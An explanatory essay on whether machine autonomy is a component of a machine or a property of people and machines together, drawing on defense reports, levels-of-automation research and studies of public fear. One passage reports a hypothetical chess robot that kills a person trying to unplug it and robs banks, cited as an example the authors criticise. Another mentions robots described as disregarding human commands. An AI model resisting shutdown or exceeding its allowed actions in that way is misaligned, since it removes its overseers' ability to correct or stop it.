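# Is Autonomy a Component of a Machine or a Property of People and Machines Together?

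## What does it mean to call a machine autonomous?

Engineers call a machine autonomous when it carries out a task without a person directing each step. People use the word for self-driving cars, drones, planetary rovers and, more recently, AI agents, which are AI models with tools that let them take actions such as running code or sending messages. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and it described cities and people long before anyone applied it to machines.

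Engineers and researchers disagree about what "autonomy" means. On the component view, autonomy is a part or feature of the machine, which a buyer can specify, pay for or measure apart from the people who use it. On the joint view, autonomy is a capability of the people, the machines and their task taken together. Much of the argument comes from work on military drones, aircraft and space rovers.

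### A drone, its software and its crew

Before a reconnaissance drone flies a planned route, someone on the ground enters a list of waypoints, the positions the aircraft has to pass through. In flight, software turns these into headings, speeds and movements of the control surfaces. A pilot in a ground station watches the track and can change it, a sensor operator points the camera, and a mission commander decides which area to observe. If the radio link fails, the aircraft turns round and flies home.

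*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a study by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, listed waypoint navigation and automatic return to base among proven capabilities that the armed services were not using enough.

The autonomous thing here could be the software, since it does the steering and engineers could in principle move it to another airframe. It could be the aircraft, because the software can't fly without wings and sensors. Or it could be the aircraft together with its crew, because flying the route is a small part of reconnaissance, and the mission fails unless somebody chooses the area and interprets the pictures.

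The board's wording supports more than one of these answers. Its summary defines autonomy as a capability that makes a particular action of a system automatic or, within programmed boundaries, self-governing. A later chapter describes it as a capability that lets the larger human-machine system (the people, machines and procedures that together carry out a task) accomplish a mission. The same chapter then counts any capability that people delegate to the machine as autonomous. This third definition seems to conflict with the second, because a job delegated to the machine appears to be something the machine does.

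### Automation and autonomy

Many engineers would call the drone automated rather than autonomous. Hager, Rus and colleagues (2015) distinguish the two clearly in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*. Automation carries out a process by preset rules, with little or no human involvement, and engineers can usually test it against a representative set of the inputs it will meet. Thermostats, cruise control and aircraft autopilots are examples. Autonomy is a property of a system that can reach a given goal without human input while following certain rules or laws, in conditions too varied for anyone to specify what to do in each. Their examples include a car that takes its passenger to an address while obeying traffic law, and a tractor that tills a field while avoiding the ditches.

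By that test, a drone that flies from one waypoint to the next is automated, but by the Defense Science Board's test it is autonomous. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* (2012), read the board's "autonomy" as the automation of a particular function within programmed limits, which leaves almost no difference between the two words. The board notes that engineers first used "autonomy" to describe the fly-ball governor, a pair of spinning weights that regulates a steam engine. The governor follows a fixed rule, so the word's history doesn't do much to separate the terms either. In *Automation*, Thomas Sheridan, an MIT engineer who studied how people control machines, uses "automation" to cover everything computers and machines do to perform tasks for people faster or more efficiently than people would, which makes autonomy one kind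 of automation.

The disagreement lasts because "fixed in advance" can refer to a machine's rules or to what it does. NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed on Mars in January 2004, could choose their own paths. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) describes the method. The rover took a pair of stereo images and built a map of the terrain in squares 20 centimetres across. It gave each square a safety score based on slope, roughness and the height of any step, then scored dozens of possible paths by the squares they crossed, with a bonus for paths that led towards the goal. It drove a short way along the best path and repeated the process. Engineers on Earth had written all of these rules, but they did not know which path the rover would take, and it safely crossed some ground that nobody on Earth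 had seen. Someone reading the code would therefore call this automation, while someone watching the rover drive would call it autonomy.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two everyday senses of "autonomy", neither of which guarantees the other. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do a task without help, as when we say that an elderly person can still live independently. Self-directedness is a machine's freedom from outside control while it does the task, like that of a province with its own parliament.

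A thermostat in the house it was made for is largely self-sufficient and self-directed. It keeps the temperature steady without supervision. If it drifts out of calibration, or is used outdoors in Antarctica, which is Bradshaw and colleagues' example of a setting beyond its design, it still switches as freely as before but does the job badly. It is then just as self-directed but much less self-sufficient. They call this combination over-trust, in which people let a machine run freely in a situation that exceeds its abilities.

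Their example of the reverse is the early Mars rovers, which could do more for themselves than NASA let them do. A sizeable team of engineers managed them closely because the consequences of failure were too serious. This is called under-reliance. The engineers' own account partly supports this. Biesiadecki and colleagues cite an earlier finding that operators of the first of these rovers, Sojourner, which landed in 1997, "greatly underused" its autonomous driving, partly out of general caution. Biesiadecki and Maimone (2006), in *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software*, add that Spirit and Opportunity could select targets of interest themselves, but that this mode also remained largely unused.

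Besides caution, speed was a reason to have people plan the route. Spirit and Opportunity could cover up to 124 metres in an hour on a path laid out by people on Earth. When they watched for obstacles themselves, they managed 36 metres in safe terrain and about 10 among rocks, because a 20-megahertz computer often needed two or three minutes to process each pair of images. The solar panels gave enough energy for at most four hours of driving a day, so on flat, open ground it made sense for people to do the planning. One could fairly reply that the slowness was itself a gap in self-sufficiency, since the rover could get there without hitting a rock but couldn't get there that day. Whether the rover could do the task without help depends on how one states the task.

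Self-sufficiency seems to be a fact about the machine, once somebody has fixed the task and the surroundings, whereas self-directedness is closer to a permission. Bradshaw and colleagues stress that only people decide how much authority to delegate. A rover could gain or lose self-directedness when the planners wrote the next day's commands, without any change to the rover.

A recent case makes it even harder to say where autonomy is located. According to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human drivers had planned rover routes for 28 years when, in December 2025, the laboratory let an AI model choose the waypoints for two drives of 210 and 246 metres. The model used orbital images and slope data. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. Human planners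 did less of the work than ever before, but the new ability lay in the planning on Earth, and the rover itself had not changed.

### Sheridan's scale

The best-known attempt to measure autonomy on a scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, they reviewed how people control remote vehicles on the seabed, especially the vehicles' mechanical arms and sensors, and set out ten levels from full human control to full computer control. Writers use the terms "levels of autonomy" and "levels of automation" interchangeably for such scales.

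Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, gives a nine-step scale. At step one the computer offers no help. At two it suggests many ways to do the task, at three it ranks them, and at four it recommends one. At five it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at six it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. From seven up it chooses and acts alone, and the steps differ only in whether it tells the person: always at seven, on request at eight, and never at nine.

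The Defense Science Board reads the original scale as a vocabulary for describing who is doing what at any time during a mission. On this reading, the drone as a whole has no level. Its steering may be at level seven while the choice of search area is at level one, and both levels can change with the weather. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) builds this idea into a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far.

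An air accident that Sheridan discusses shows why such a vocabulary is useful. In 2013 Asiana flight 214 was descending towards San Francisco when the pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. That switched the automatic throttle into a mode in which it no longer controlled airspeed. Neither the two pilots nor an observer on the flight deck noticed. The aircraft slowed, sank and struck the seawall short of the runway. The job of maintaining airspeed had passed from the machine to the crew without their knowledge.

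*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) treats computer autonomy as the central goal of the 1978 levels, and objects that a single scale makes every gain in automation a loss of human control. Sheridan's later writing better fits the view that the levels were not meant to promote autonomy. He insists that people can be partly in the control loop, and he takes the research to favour some level between the extremes. The Defense Science Board objected to people who had turned the levels into a development plan for machines.

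*Beyond Levels of Automation* (2024) notes that levels describe how a person and a machine share the work. This is related to how far the machine can run without intervention, but the scale does not measure that on any reading. A machine that does the work badly can still be at step nine if somebody assigns it that role.

### Governing oneself

Philosophers usually mean something much more demanding by autonomy than engineers do. For Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a will is autonomous when it gives itself the law it acts on. A will that takes its law from anything else, including appetite, is not autonomous, so autonomy requires more than doing as one likes. Kant also held that rational beings differ from the rest of nature in setting their own ends. A drone sets no ends, because its route, its search area and the reason for its flight all come from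 people.

In *Autonomy*, a chapter on the ethics of AI, Wheeler tries to connect the philosophical and engineering senses of autonomy through control. An agent lacks autonomy when it lacks control over its own behaviour, and control comes in degrees. Wheeler borrows three measures from the philosopher Margaret Boden: how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms that direct its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arise within the agent instead of coming from a designer, and how far the agent can reflect on them and change them. A machine that scored well on all three might still lack what Wheeler calls full autonomy, which requires a life-plan of one's own and the ability to revise it. Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons are autonomous only in the milder sense that people cede significant control to them.

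Some computer scientists also use the demanding sense. Bradshaw and colleagues mention Michael Luck and others, who defined an autonomous program as one that generates its own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues classify this under self-sufficiency, which seems a poor fit, since a program could generate goals without being able to achieve any of them. It is better to treat goal-setting separately.

### Where the two views part

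The view that autonomy is a component of a machine fits common sense. If the same crew operates two drones, and one flies home when the link fails while the other circles until it runs out of fuel, the difference is in the machines. A buyer can write that difference into a contract, and an engineer can test for it. The drone's need for people and a suitable task doesn't refute this view, since top speed is a property of a car even though the car needs a driver and a road to reach it. The view is also compatible with human supervision. Hager and colleagues define autonomy as a property of a system that works without human input, and they envision mines and disaster sites where people supervise such systems from a distance.

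Defenders of the joint view would say that autonomy is better compared to a lap time, which depends on the driver as well as the car. Bradshaw and colleagues treat autonomy as an idealized description of how a machine, its work and its situation interact. No machine or person performs competently in every task and setting, so calling a machine "autonomous" without naming a task conveys very little. The Defense Science Board adds that people supervise every autonomous system at some level, and that designers write the limits on what the computer may decide into its software.

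The two sides disagree partly because they are often answering different questions. One is what autonomy is, another is how to design and buy machines, and a third is how to talk about them in public. The board addresses all three within a few lines. It complains that definitions of autonomy are unsatisfactory because they treat it as a "widget or discrete component". It also says that the effort to agree on a definition has wasted time and money and may be feeding fears of unbounded autonomy, meaning a machine that acts outside any limit people have set.

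Someone can accept one of these complaints and reject another. For example, they could hold that autonomy is in the machine and still think it foolish to buy a drone without asking how its crew will work with it. The board, by contrast, defines autonomy as a capability of the larger system, but tells the armed services to separate the "autonomy software" from the vehicle so that they can upgrade it without buying new aircraft. That is sensible purchasing advice, and it treats autonomy as a component. The board's later work does this too. The abstract of Llorens's *Defense Science Board Summer Study on Autonomy* contains the phrase "embedding autonomous functionality into systems". A definition could also alarm or reassure people whether or not it is accurate. Whether calling autonomy a component actually frightens anyone is a question about readers and listeners, which analysis of the concept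 cannot settle.

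## Why did the Defense Science Board say autonomy is not a component?

The Defense Science Board wanted the US armed services to use more autonomy, and it criticized the component view because it thought that view was hindering them. Its task force, chaired by Murphy and Shields, had instructions to look for missed opportunities and obstacles. *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (Murphy and Shields, 2012) lists twelve members, including two retired Air Force generals, a retired admiral and David Woods, who studies how people work with automation. The task force found that proven software for taking off, landing and planning a path often went unused. It blamed poor design, hurried deployment and mistaken ideas about what autonomy is.

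### From a definition to a brittle drone

The task force saw that the services, and even groups within one service, were spending time and money on defining autonomy. Many planners had turned Sheridan's levels into roadmaps listing the functions that a vehicle's computer must have to reach the next level. The board thought these planners had misread the levels, which were a vocabulary for describing one moment in a mission. The planners had concluded that a vehicle has a single level, that autonomy means handing a complete task to the computer, and that each level is a harder engineering job than the one below.

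According to the board, a programme that follows such a roadmap puts its effort into the computer. Engineers add functions because the milestones are based on them, and put less work into the displays and tools that show operators and commanders whether the machine is still serving the mission's priorities. The resulting design is brittle, meaning it works well in the conditions its designers expected and badly in others. When conditions change, the services add people to compensate, so a machine meant to save staff can end up needing more of them. Operators who can't see what it is doing stop trusting it, and commanders start to think in terms of "us versus the computer". Useful functions then stay switched off, which is the problem the task force set out to explain. The board also thinks this way of talking adds to fears of unbounded autonomy, but the engineering argument doesn't depend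 on that.

The later steps of the board's argument are better supported than the first. The board gives examples of overstretched crews and of new kinds of failure in more autonomous weapons, including deaths from friendly fire, but it does not trace any of these back through a roadmap to a definition. It also gives a competing explanation, that most unmanned systems were rushed to war without enough training or support and bypassed formal testing, so crews often learned to use them in combat. A drone built and fielded that way would probably be brittle whatever its makers meant by "autonomy". The task force is credible when it says the roadmaps wasted money, but its evidence that they caused bad designs is weaker.

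The board has a separate objection to treating autonomy as part of the vehicle. The software that plans a drone's route and the software that sorts its pictures rely on the same programming methods, though only the first affects how the drone flies. If buyers treat "vehicle autonomy" as something special, they pay for the same work twice and end up with programs that don't work together. This is a good reason to stop thinking of autonomy as part of the aircraft, but it does little to show that autonomy isn't a component, because software that works equally well in the air or on the ground is a clear example of one.

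### The board's own definitions

The board's argument works only if autonomy is a capability of the larger system, but the board doesn't consistently describe it that way. At the start of its technical chapter, it calls autonomy a capability that "enables the larger human-machine system" to accomplish a mission. Such a capability could belong entirely to the machine, much as a radio enables a patrol to call for help. Two pages later, the board describes autonomy as something the whole system can do because of "the integration of human and machine abilities". Only this second description expresses the joint view, in which people and machines produce autonomy by working together.

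The board's other two definitions fit the radio better. One covers actions that are automatic or self-governing within programmed limits, and the other covers anything people delegate to the machine. Perhaps the most sensible way to reconcile all four definitions is to reserve "autonomous" for the delegated function and use "autonomous system" for the people and machines together. The board could then still say that there are no fully autonomous systems, while allowing that a machine may perform some functions entirely by itself.

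On that reading, though, the board disagrees much less with the component view. Someone who thinks autonomy is part of the machine could still accept the board's claim that a function is worth having only if it suits the mission, the surroundings, the vehicle and the users. They could also agree that "there is no value without context", as the board writes, and accept its warning against adding autonomy to repair a badly designed vehicle.

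Four years later, the Defense Science Board redefined autonomy in its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016). C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) quotes the new definition. Autonomy results when someone delegates a decision to an authorized entity that may act within specific boundaries. To be autonomous, a system must also be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" in pursuit of its goals. A system whose rules permit no deviation is automated, not autonomous. So a drone that can only fly from waypoint to waypoint counted as autonomous in 2012 but doesn't under the 2016 definition.

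The two halves of the later definition, delegation and the ability to compose a course of action, correspond fairly well to self-directedness and self-sufficiency. Delegation is a permission that people give, but the system itself must have the ability. This definition is clearer than any of the 2012 ones because it again treats half of autonomy as a property of the machine.

### Rank, phase and trade-offs

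The 2012 task force proposed replacing levels of autonomy with a framework for deciding which mental work goes to people and which to computers. Designers consider that division by rank in the chain of command, by phase of the mission, and by its effect on the performance of the whole system. The board presents it as a "candidate" framework rather than a finished method.

Suppose a commander needs to know whether supply trucks are crossing a bridge at night, and a section has two drones to watch it.

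The view by rank sorts decisions by who makes them. The mission commander decides that the bridge matters, and what to do if the trucks go elsewhere. The section leader decides how the two drones will share the night. Each drone's pilot and sensor operator look after the flight, the camera, the radio link and the condition of the aircraft. Software could help at every rank, for instance by assigning aircraft to targets or picking out images worth attention, but the board found most of it at the lowest rank, with the vehicle. The board also warns that more autonomy at one rank makes coordination between ranks more important. For example, if the second drone reroutes itself around a storm and will arrive late, the section leader has to know, because the first will soon run low on fuel.

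The view by phase shows when software can help. Before take-off it can propose routes, while people set the limits on what each drone may do alone. During the watch it can steer, and it could also check whether the plan still makes sense. At the end it can sort the pictures, fly the drone home and land it. The board found that most of the effort had gone into routine tasks in the middle of missions, such as navigating along a planned route.

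Suppose the drivers abandon the bridge at two in the morning and start using a ford upstream. A drone with excellent navigation will keep filming the empty bridge. The mission can recover if software flags the missing trucks, the sensor operator widens the view, the commander changes the target and software computes a new route. The initiative passes between people and computers several times in a few minutes. This is what the board means by a division of work that has to change as events unfold.

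To describe the system as a whole, the board compares it to a balloon. Autonomy can expand what the system can do, but the balloon can burst if designers ignore any of five trade-offs.

| Trade-off | What designers have to balance | Possible gain | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best result in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones | More precise results | Brittleness |
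| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | Better use of computing power | Staying locked into the wrong plan |
| Impact | Central against distributed decisions | Action at the right rank | High cost of coordination |
| Perspectives | Local against global views | The right scale and level of detail | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Trust, and risks that match priorities | Breakdown of cooperation |

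All five trade-offs come up at the bridge. Route software tuned to the forecast saves fuel but may cope badly with the storm (fitness). An efficient filming schedule leaves no time to check whether the trucks have gone elsewhere (plans). If each drone may leave the bridge when it likes, both may chase the same truck, but if the section leader has to approve every turn, the truck gets away (impact). A close-up that shows a number plate can't show the ford (perspectives). Staying another hour might finish tonight's job but use up the fuel reserved for the drone's return, so somebody must be in charge of protecting that reserve (responsibility). The board's introductory list seems to swap its descriptions of impact and perspectives, though its table and longer discussion agree with each other.

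Both drones might have scored well all night on a single scale for the whole vehicle, even while they filmed nothing. The framework directs attention to the step where the mission went wrong. However, it produces no number for comparing two bids, and the board admits that designers still lack a formal measure of brittleness. The board also writes of choosing "where and how to inject autonomy", which suggests that autonomy is a component that can be added to a machine.

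### The seven myths

In a 2013 essay, Bradshaw and colleagues started from the board's findings and listed seven myths about autonomy: that it has a single dimension, that levels of autonomy are a sound basis for roadmaps, that autonomy is a widget, that "autonomous systems" are autonomous, that full autonomy would end the need for collaboration, that machines simply replace or multiply human effort, and that full autonomy is both possible and always desirable. Woods, one of the four people who wrote the essay, also sat on the task force, so the essay develops the board's argument and can't count as independent support for it.

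The essay adds several objections to levels. A scale treats different kinds of work, such as doing a task and coordinating with others about it, as interchangeable. It encourages designers to picture activities in sequence when many happen at once. It divides duties between person and machine, whereas members of a good team also help each other with their parts. It gives little guidance to engineers who have to turn a design into software. Bradshaw and colleagues also say it isn't always clear which of two arrangements is higher, which may be the most damaging objection because a scale needs an order.

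"The Seven Deadly Myths of 'Autonomous Systems'" argues that autonomy is not a widget because the word describes how the machine, the work and the situation interact, not "a particular kind of technology." It also argues that the widget myth leads directly to the next one, the belief that some systems simply are autonomous.

They counter that belief with the example of a Navy SEAL on a mission. Most people would call him highly autonomous, yet he depends on his team for work that no one could do alone, and the team depends on the wider mission and on other units nearby. Machines depend on circumstances too. Software may perform very well inside its "competence envelope", the range of conditions its designers had in mind, and fail badly when pushed outside it.

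This shows that autonomy is relative to a task and a setting, but not that it belongs to the team. A car needs a road, but that doesn't make top speed a property of the road. The Seal example could even support the view that autonomy belongs to the individual. A raw recruit with the same team and the same orders would need far more direction, and it is natural to attribute that difference to the men themselves. So the argument counts against selling "autonomy" without saying what it is for, but not against claiming that a particular machine can do a particular job unaided.

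The rest of the list concerns what happens to people when machines take over some of their work. The US Navy had hoped that more capable machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews. Bradshaw and colleagues answer that a machine changes the human job, because someone now has to set its goals, watch its progress and step in when it goes wrong. They also cite what Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, under which organisations use any improvement to demand more work at a faster pace, so the workload doesn't fall as promised. They accept that minimal human involvement makes sense for some factory jobs and for Remote Agent, the software NASA designed for distant spacecraft that couldn't wait for instructions from Earth.

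### The defence of levels

Researchers kept using levels despite the board's advice. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to how to model the interaction between humans and automation. David Kaber of North Carolina State University wrote the opening article and other specialists responded, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*.

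Kaber accepted that experiments on levels of automation had given conflicting results. Jamieson and Skraaning, who disagree with him, report in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that he gave two reasons for keeping the levels anyway. He said that they are "handy" and that designers should be slow to discard the best tool they have before a replacement exists. He wanted more detailed levels that describe how well people perform at each one, how hard they work and how well they follow what is going on.

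*Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (Kaber, 2019), a later set of slides, gives levels a fairly modest role. Designers use them at the concept stage to sketch a division of work and its likely effects. They then turn to other methods, including one from Matthew Johnson, a co-author of the seven myths, that examines how people and machines depend on each other. This is a reasonable response to the complaint that levels offer too little guidance, though it largely accepts that complaint.

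The US Air Force's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which Mica Endsley issued as the service's chief scientist, had earlier given the best answer to the board's specific complaints. Endsley gives each function its own level of autonomy and lets that level change during a mission. The lowest level is fully manual work. At higher levels, machines carry out human decisions, combine data or rank options. Next comes supervisory control, where the machine does everything but a person sets the goals and can intervene, and the last level is full autonomy. The scheme is meant to let airmen and machines pass control back and forth smoothly. Endsley argues that people understand events better at the intermediate levels than under full autonomy because they stay active.

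That refutes the claim that levels assign one rating to a whole vehicle for a whole mission. It also shows that a designer can use levels and still pay close attention to the people involved. The remaining objection is that planners used levels badly, which was always a large part of the board's argument.

The case that those planners misread Sheridan is less clear than the board suggests. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and never intended them as guidance for design. But in 2000 Sheridan, with Parasuraman and colleagues, offered types and levels as "an objective basis" for deciding what to automate, so anyone who later treated levels as a design tool had support from one of the people who proposed them.

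The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) went further than Kaber and stated that he and Endsley had refuted the criticisms from the board and from Bradshaw and colleagues, partly on the ground that levels give a formal meaning to "semi-autonomous". Endsley chaired the committee that wrote the report, so its verdict is about as independent as Woods's support for the board. But the committee also included John Lee, Christopher Miller and Mary Cummings, who had all found fault with levels in the 2018 exchange. Cummings had seen no use for them in design beyond classifying systems.

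Designers would like to use a level of automation to predict how people will perform. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that this is possible in complex work, though the evidence does not refute it. They went through a 2014 review of 18 experiments and found only four with participants who weren't students. They added their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators on a full simulator. In routine work, performance was better with a higher degree of automation in one of the five experiments, worse in another and unchanged in three. The nuclear operators became more aware of their situation as automation increased, contrary to the usual worry that awareness falls.

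The five experiments show that the apparent success of levels comes mostly from students doing laboratory tasks. They don't show that levels never predict anything, because there are only five and one gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that changes to the underlying model can address some concerns about its usefulness. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that 65 years is a long time to wait for a theory to mature.

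They also report that several airlines wrote fixed levels of automation into their policies for pilots and later dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on separately and in different combinations, which a single scale can't describe. One such combination contributed to the Asiana crash at San Francisco. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker who had reviewed two sets of levels with colleagues asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes.

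Endsley's separate level for each function would handle the airlines' problem. But Jamieson and Skraaning warn that if every function has its own scale, and levels shift with the circumstances, designers may end up describing each arrangement without being able to make general predictions about any of them. That seems right, and it suggests that levels are adequate for recording who is doing what but poor for working out who should do it.

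Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* also supplies good evidence for the board's underlying concern. It describes a conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its human overseers are to notice critical information and take over when they must. An engineer who improves only the machine can therefore make an emergency more dangerous. Endsley defends levels, but agrees with the critics that nobody can judge such a design by looking at the computer alone.

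The objection about ordering also still applies. Endsley's list puts software that flies where a pilot sends it before software that moves nothing and combines sensor data into a clearer picture. If the list is a ranking, it is hard to see why the data software should have more autonomy. Different scales also treat similar functions differently. Endsley's example of full autonomy is a system on the F-16 fighter that detects an imminent crash into the ground, takes control at the last instant, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. Automatic emergency braking does a comparable job in a car, but Jamieson and Skraaning note that the car industry's standard scale, from the engineering body SAE, leaves it out.

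The F-16 system is also hard to reconcile with the board's position. Endsley describes it as acting without human guidance and giving the pilot no chance to intervene. The board told commanders that people supervise every system to some degree, but during the few seconds when the F-16 system acts, that is true only if writing the software beforehand counts as supervision.

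## Does defining autonomy as a component make people fear machines?

The Defense Science Board thought some commanders were afraid, which is partly why it assured them that people supervise every system. It wrote that the word "autonomy" often makes journalists and some military leaders imagine computers acting without control, and that in some cases this was holding back useful machines. It partly blamed the view that autonomy is a component of a machine. The Board is right about this only if holding that view makes people more afraid than they would otherwise be.

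The board makes the claim with varying confidence. It writes that the attempt to define autonomy "may be contributing to fears of unbounded autonomy", but in the same short section it writes, without the "may", that framing autonomy as levels reinforces those fears. In the summary the board suspects the word itself, while in the technical chapter it variously suspects the effort to define the word, the ambition to build sophisticated functions, the use of levels, and the habit of treating autonomy as a widget. The cause matters because if the word frightens people, the board's preferred definition will frighten them too.

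None of these passages cites a survey, an interview or an experiment about fear. The retired officers on the task force may well have met frightened commanders, but that wouldn't tell them where the fear came from. The board itself offers another explanation, which is that commanders and operators doubted the software would work as intended in every situation, and poor design and rushed deployment gave them grounds for doubt. An officer who has watched a drone malfunction has a reason to be wary whatever definition he learned. The fear could also come before the definition, since someone who already sees the computer as a rival may naturally think of autonomy as something inside it.

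Fiction may also make people fear machines. *Autonomy in AI Systems* (Walsh, Mahesh and Trumbach, 2021) cites a 2018 finding by Young and Carpenter that people with more exposure to science fiction were more afraid of AI. That is only a correlation, but the fear is older than the definitions. The Karel Čapek play that introduced the word "robot" had robots attacking people more than half a century before Sheridan and Verplank listed their levels.

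### From a vacuum cleaner to free will

*Reframing AI Discourse* (Johnson and Verdicchio, 2017) gives a fuller account of how talk of autonomy might frighten people. It distinguishes computational artefacts from AI systems. An artefact is a program, or a machine that a program runs. An AI system is the artefact together with the people who launch it, watch it and use its results, and the institutions that give those results a meaning. Their companion essay, *AI Anxiety*, compares the distinction to the difference between a trading program and a stock exchange.

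They use a trading program to work out what autonomy means for an artefact. The program buys shares in the best company available, according to its programmers' criteria. When two companies tie, one version of the program messages its user and waits for an answer. Another version breaks the tie itself, perhaps by choosing the company that comes first alphabetically or by generating a random number. The version that doesn't wait seems more autonomous.

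Running without help isn't enough to make a program autonomous, though, because a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers does that too. The programmer fixed all of that program's steps in advance, whereas the trading program's purchases depend on data that arrive while it is running. Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that an artefact is autonomous when its course of action is determined at run time, in response to its surroundings and without human intervention. It becomes more autonomous as it needs less help and can do more things.

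Such a machine is hard to predict, mostly because people don't know what input it is getting. The owner of a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, can't say which way it will turn next, since that depends on the furniture and on calculations the owner never sees. But the owner can be sure that it won't climb the walls or fly, because it has no parts that would let it. Johnson and Verdicchio think the same holds for machines that learn. Microsoft withdrew a chatbot after it began repeating racial slurs it had picked up from Twitter users. The content of its tweets was a surprise, but it didn't learn to do anything besides tweet, such as break into bank accounts.

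Johnson and Verdicchio argue that when people who don't know how computers work hear that a machine has autonomy, they think of human autonomy, which involves free will and interests of one's own, and infer that programming can't control the machine. Johnson and Verdicchio accuse some experts of the same mistake. Their main example is Steve Omohundro, who described a chess-playing robot that kills a person trying to unplug it and robs banks to pay for chess books. Johnson and Verdicchio ask who gave a chess robot the hardware and software for killing. They call the habit of ignoring the people who equip and program a machine "sociotechnical blindness".

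Their reassurance was more convincing in 2017 than it is now. A program that can write and run code can do far more than a vacuum cleaner, without anyone adding hardware such as an arm. But their account of what causes the fear is still useful, whether or not the fear is warranted.

Johnson and Verdicchio blame the component view for people's fear of machines less than one might expect. They say that the Roomba is autonomous, and that sensors and moving parts add to an artefact's autonomy. In their account, people mistakenly confuse this modest run-time autonomy with free will. An engineer could correct that mistake for the public and still think of autonomy as a feature of the machine.

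*AI Anxiety* argues that people should worry about those who fund, design and release AI. It accepts that badly bounded AI can escape human control, and it says that fear is justified because people will decide what kind of AI we get. It doesn't promise that a wider view of autonomy would calm anyone, and a reader who accepted its argument might be just as anxious as before, but about companies and governments.

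Johnson and Verdicchio support their account by analysing what futurists have written, and they did not measure what the public believes. Later research by Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, supports part of it. They asked 124 American adults to define autonomy, and the answers focused on independence, freedom, decision-making and control. Another 100 people ranked the capacities that go with autonomy, and the core ones included free will and changing one's own goals. The word therefore suggests free will to many people, but these findings don't show that people think an autonomous vacuum cleaner has free will.

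Walsh and colleagues also blame the vocabulary of AI for some irrational fears, but their remedy is the opposite of the board's. They want people to examine which functions inside the system are autonomous. Software that analyses a shop's sales, for example, may constantly take in new figures but be unable to look for new sources of data. This description treats autonomy as a component, and it is fairly comforting because a list of what the machine can do by itself also shows the limits of its abilities. It is at least as plausible that such a description would reduce fear as that it would increase it.

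### What happens when people think a machine is autonomous

Experiments give better evidence, although they test a slightly different claim from the board's. In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only follow commands.

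People who viewed the supposedly autonomous robots rated robots in general as more threatening, both to jobs, resources and safety and to people's sense of being distinctively human. They also had more negative attitudes to robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of perceived threat helped explain the link between autonomy and these attitudes, and the threat to jobs, resources and safety was often the stronger factor.

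The experiment supports the board less than it first appears to, because viewers heard that the robot could disregard commands, which is close to the definition of unbounded autonomy. It shows, unsurprisingly, that people find such a robot threatening, but it can't separate the effect of autonomy from that of disobedience. A drone that flies home when its radio fails is autonomous by the board's definition without defying anyone.

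Pauketat and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 2,702 American participants in total. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary artificial assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In one version, Corion acts independently of others and can turn itself on. When a breeze cools the room, it switches itself on and decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In the other version, it can do none of this and stays off until someone turns it on. Participants then rated how much they agreed with various statements, for example that robots and AIs may harm future generations.

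In the experiment that varied only autonomy, the description strongly affected how autonomous Corion seemed to the 254 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its autonomy at 75 in the more autonomous version and 12 in the other. Their sense that AI is harmful was only about half a point higher on a seven-point scale in the more autonomous version. That is a small effect by psychologists' standards, at 0.28 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread).

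The effect was smaller still in two later experiments, which also varied whether Corion had feelings. Autonomy accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in perceived harm in the earlier experiment, but roughly 1 per cent in the later one with 741 people and 0.3 per cent in the one with 1,451. The earlier estimate may have been too high, although the later participants also had more to read and think about.

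The autonomous Corion did not make people more willing to support bans on advanced AI in any of the three. This is hard to reconcile with the opposition to research that Złotowski and colleagues found. Perhaps a video of robots that can ignore orders is more alarming than a page about an office assistant, or perhaps people oppose research more readily than they support a ban.

Reading about an autonomous Corion also made people more inclined to say that AIs deserve respect and fair treatment, and this effect was somewhat larger than the effect on perceived harm. People rated Corion's capacity to feel about 30 points higher out of 100, though the description of its autonomy did not mention feelings. This is a fairly clear case of what Johnson and Verdicchio describe, where people go from imagining independent action to imagining something like a human mind, but here it doesn't lead mainly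 to fear.

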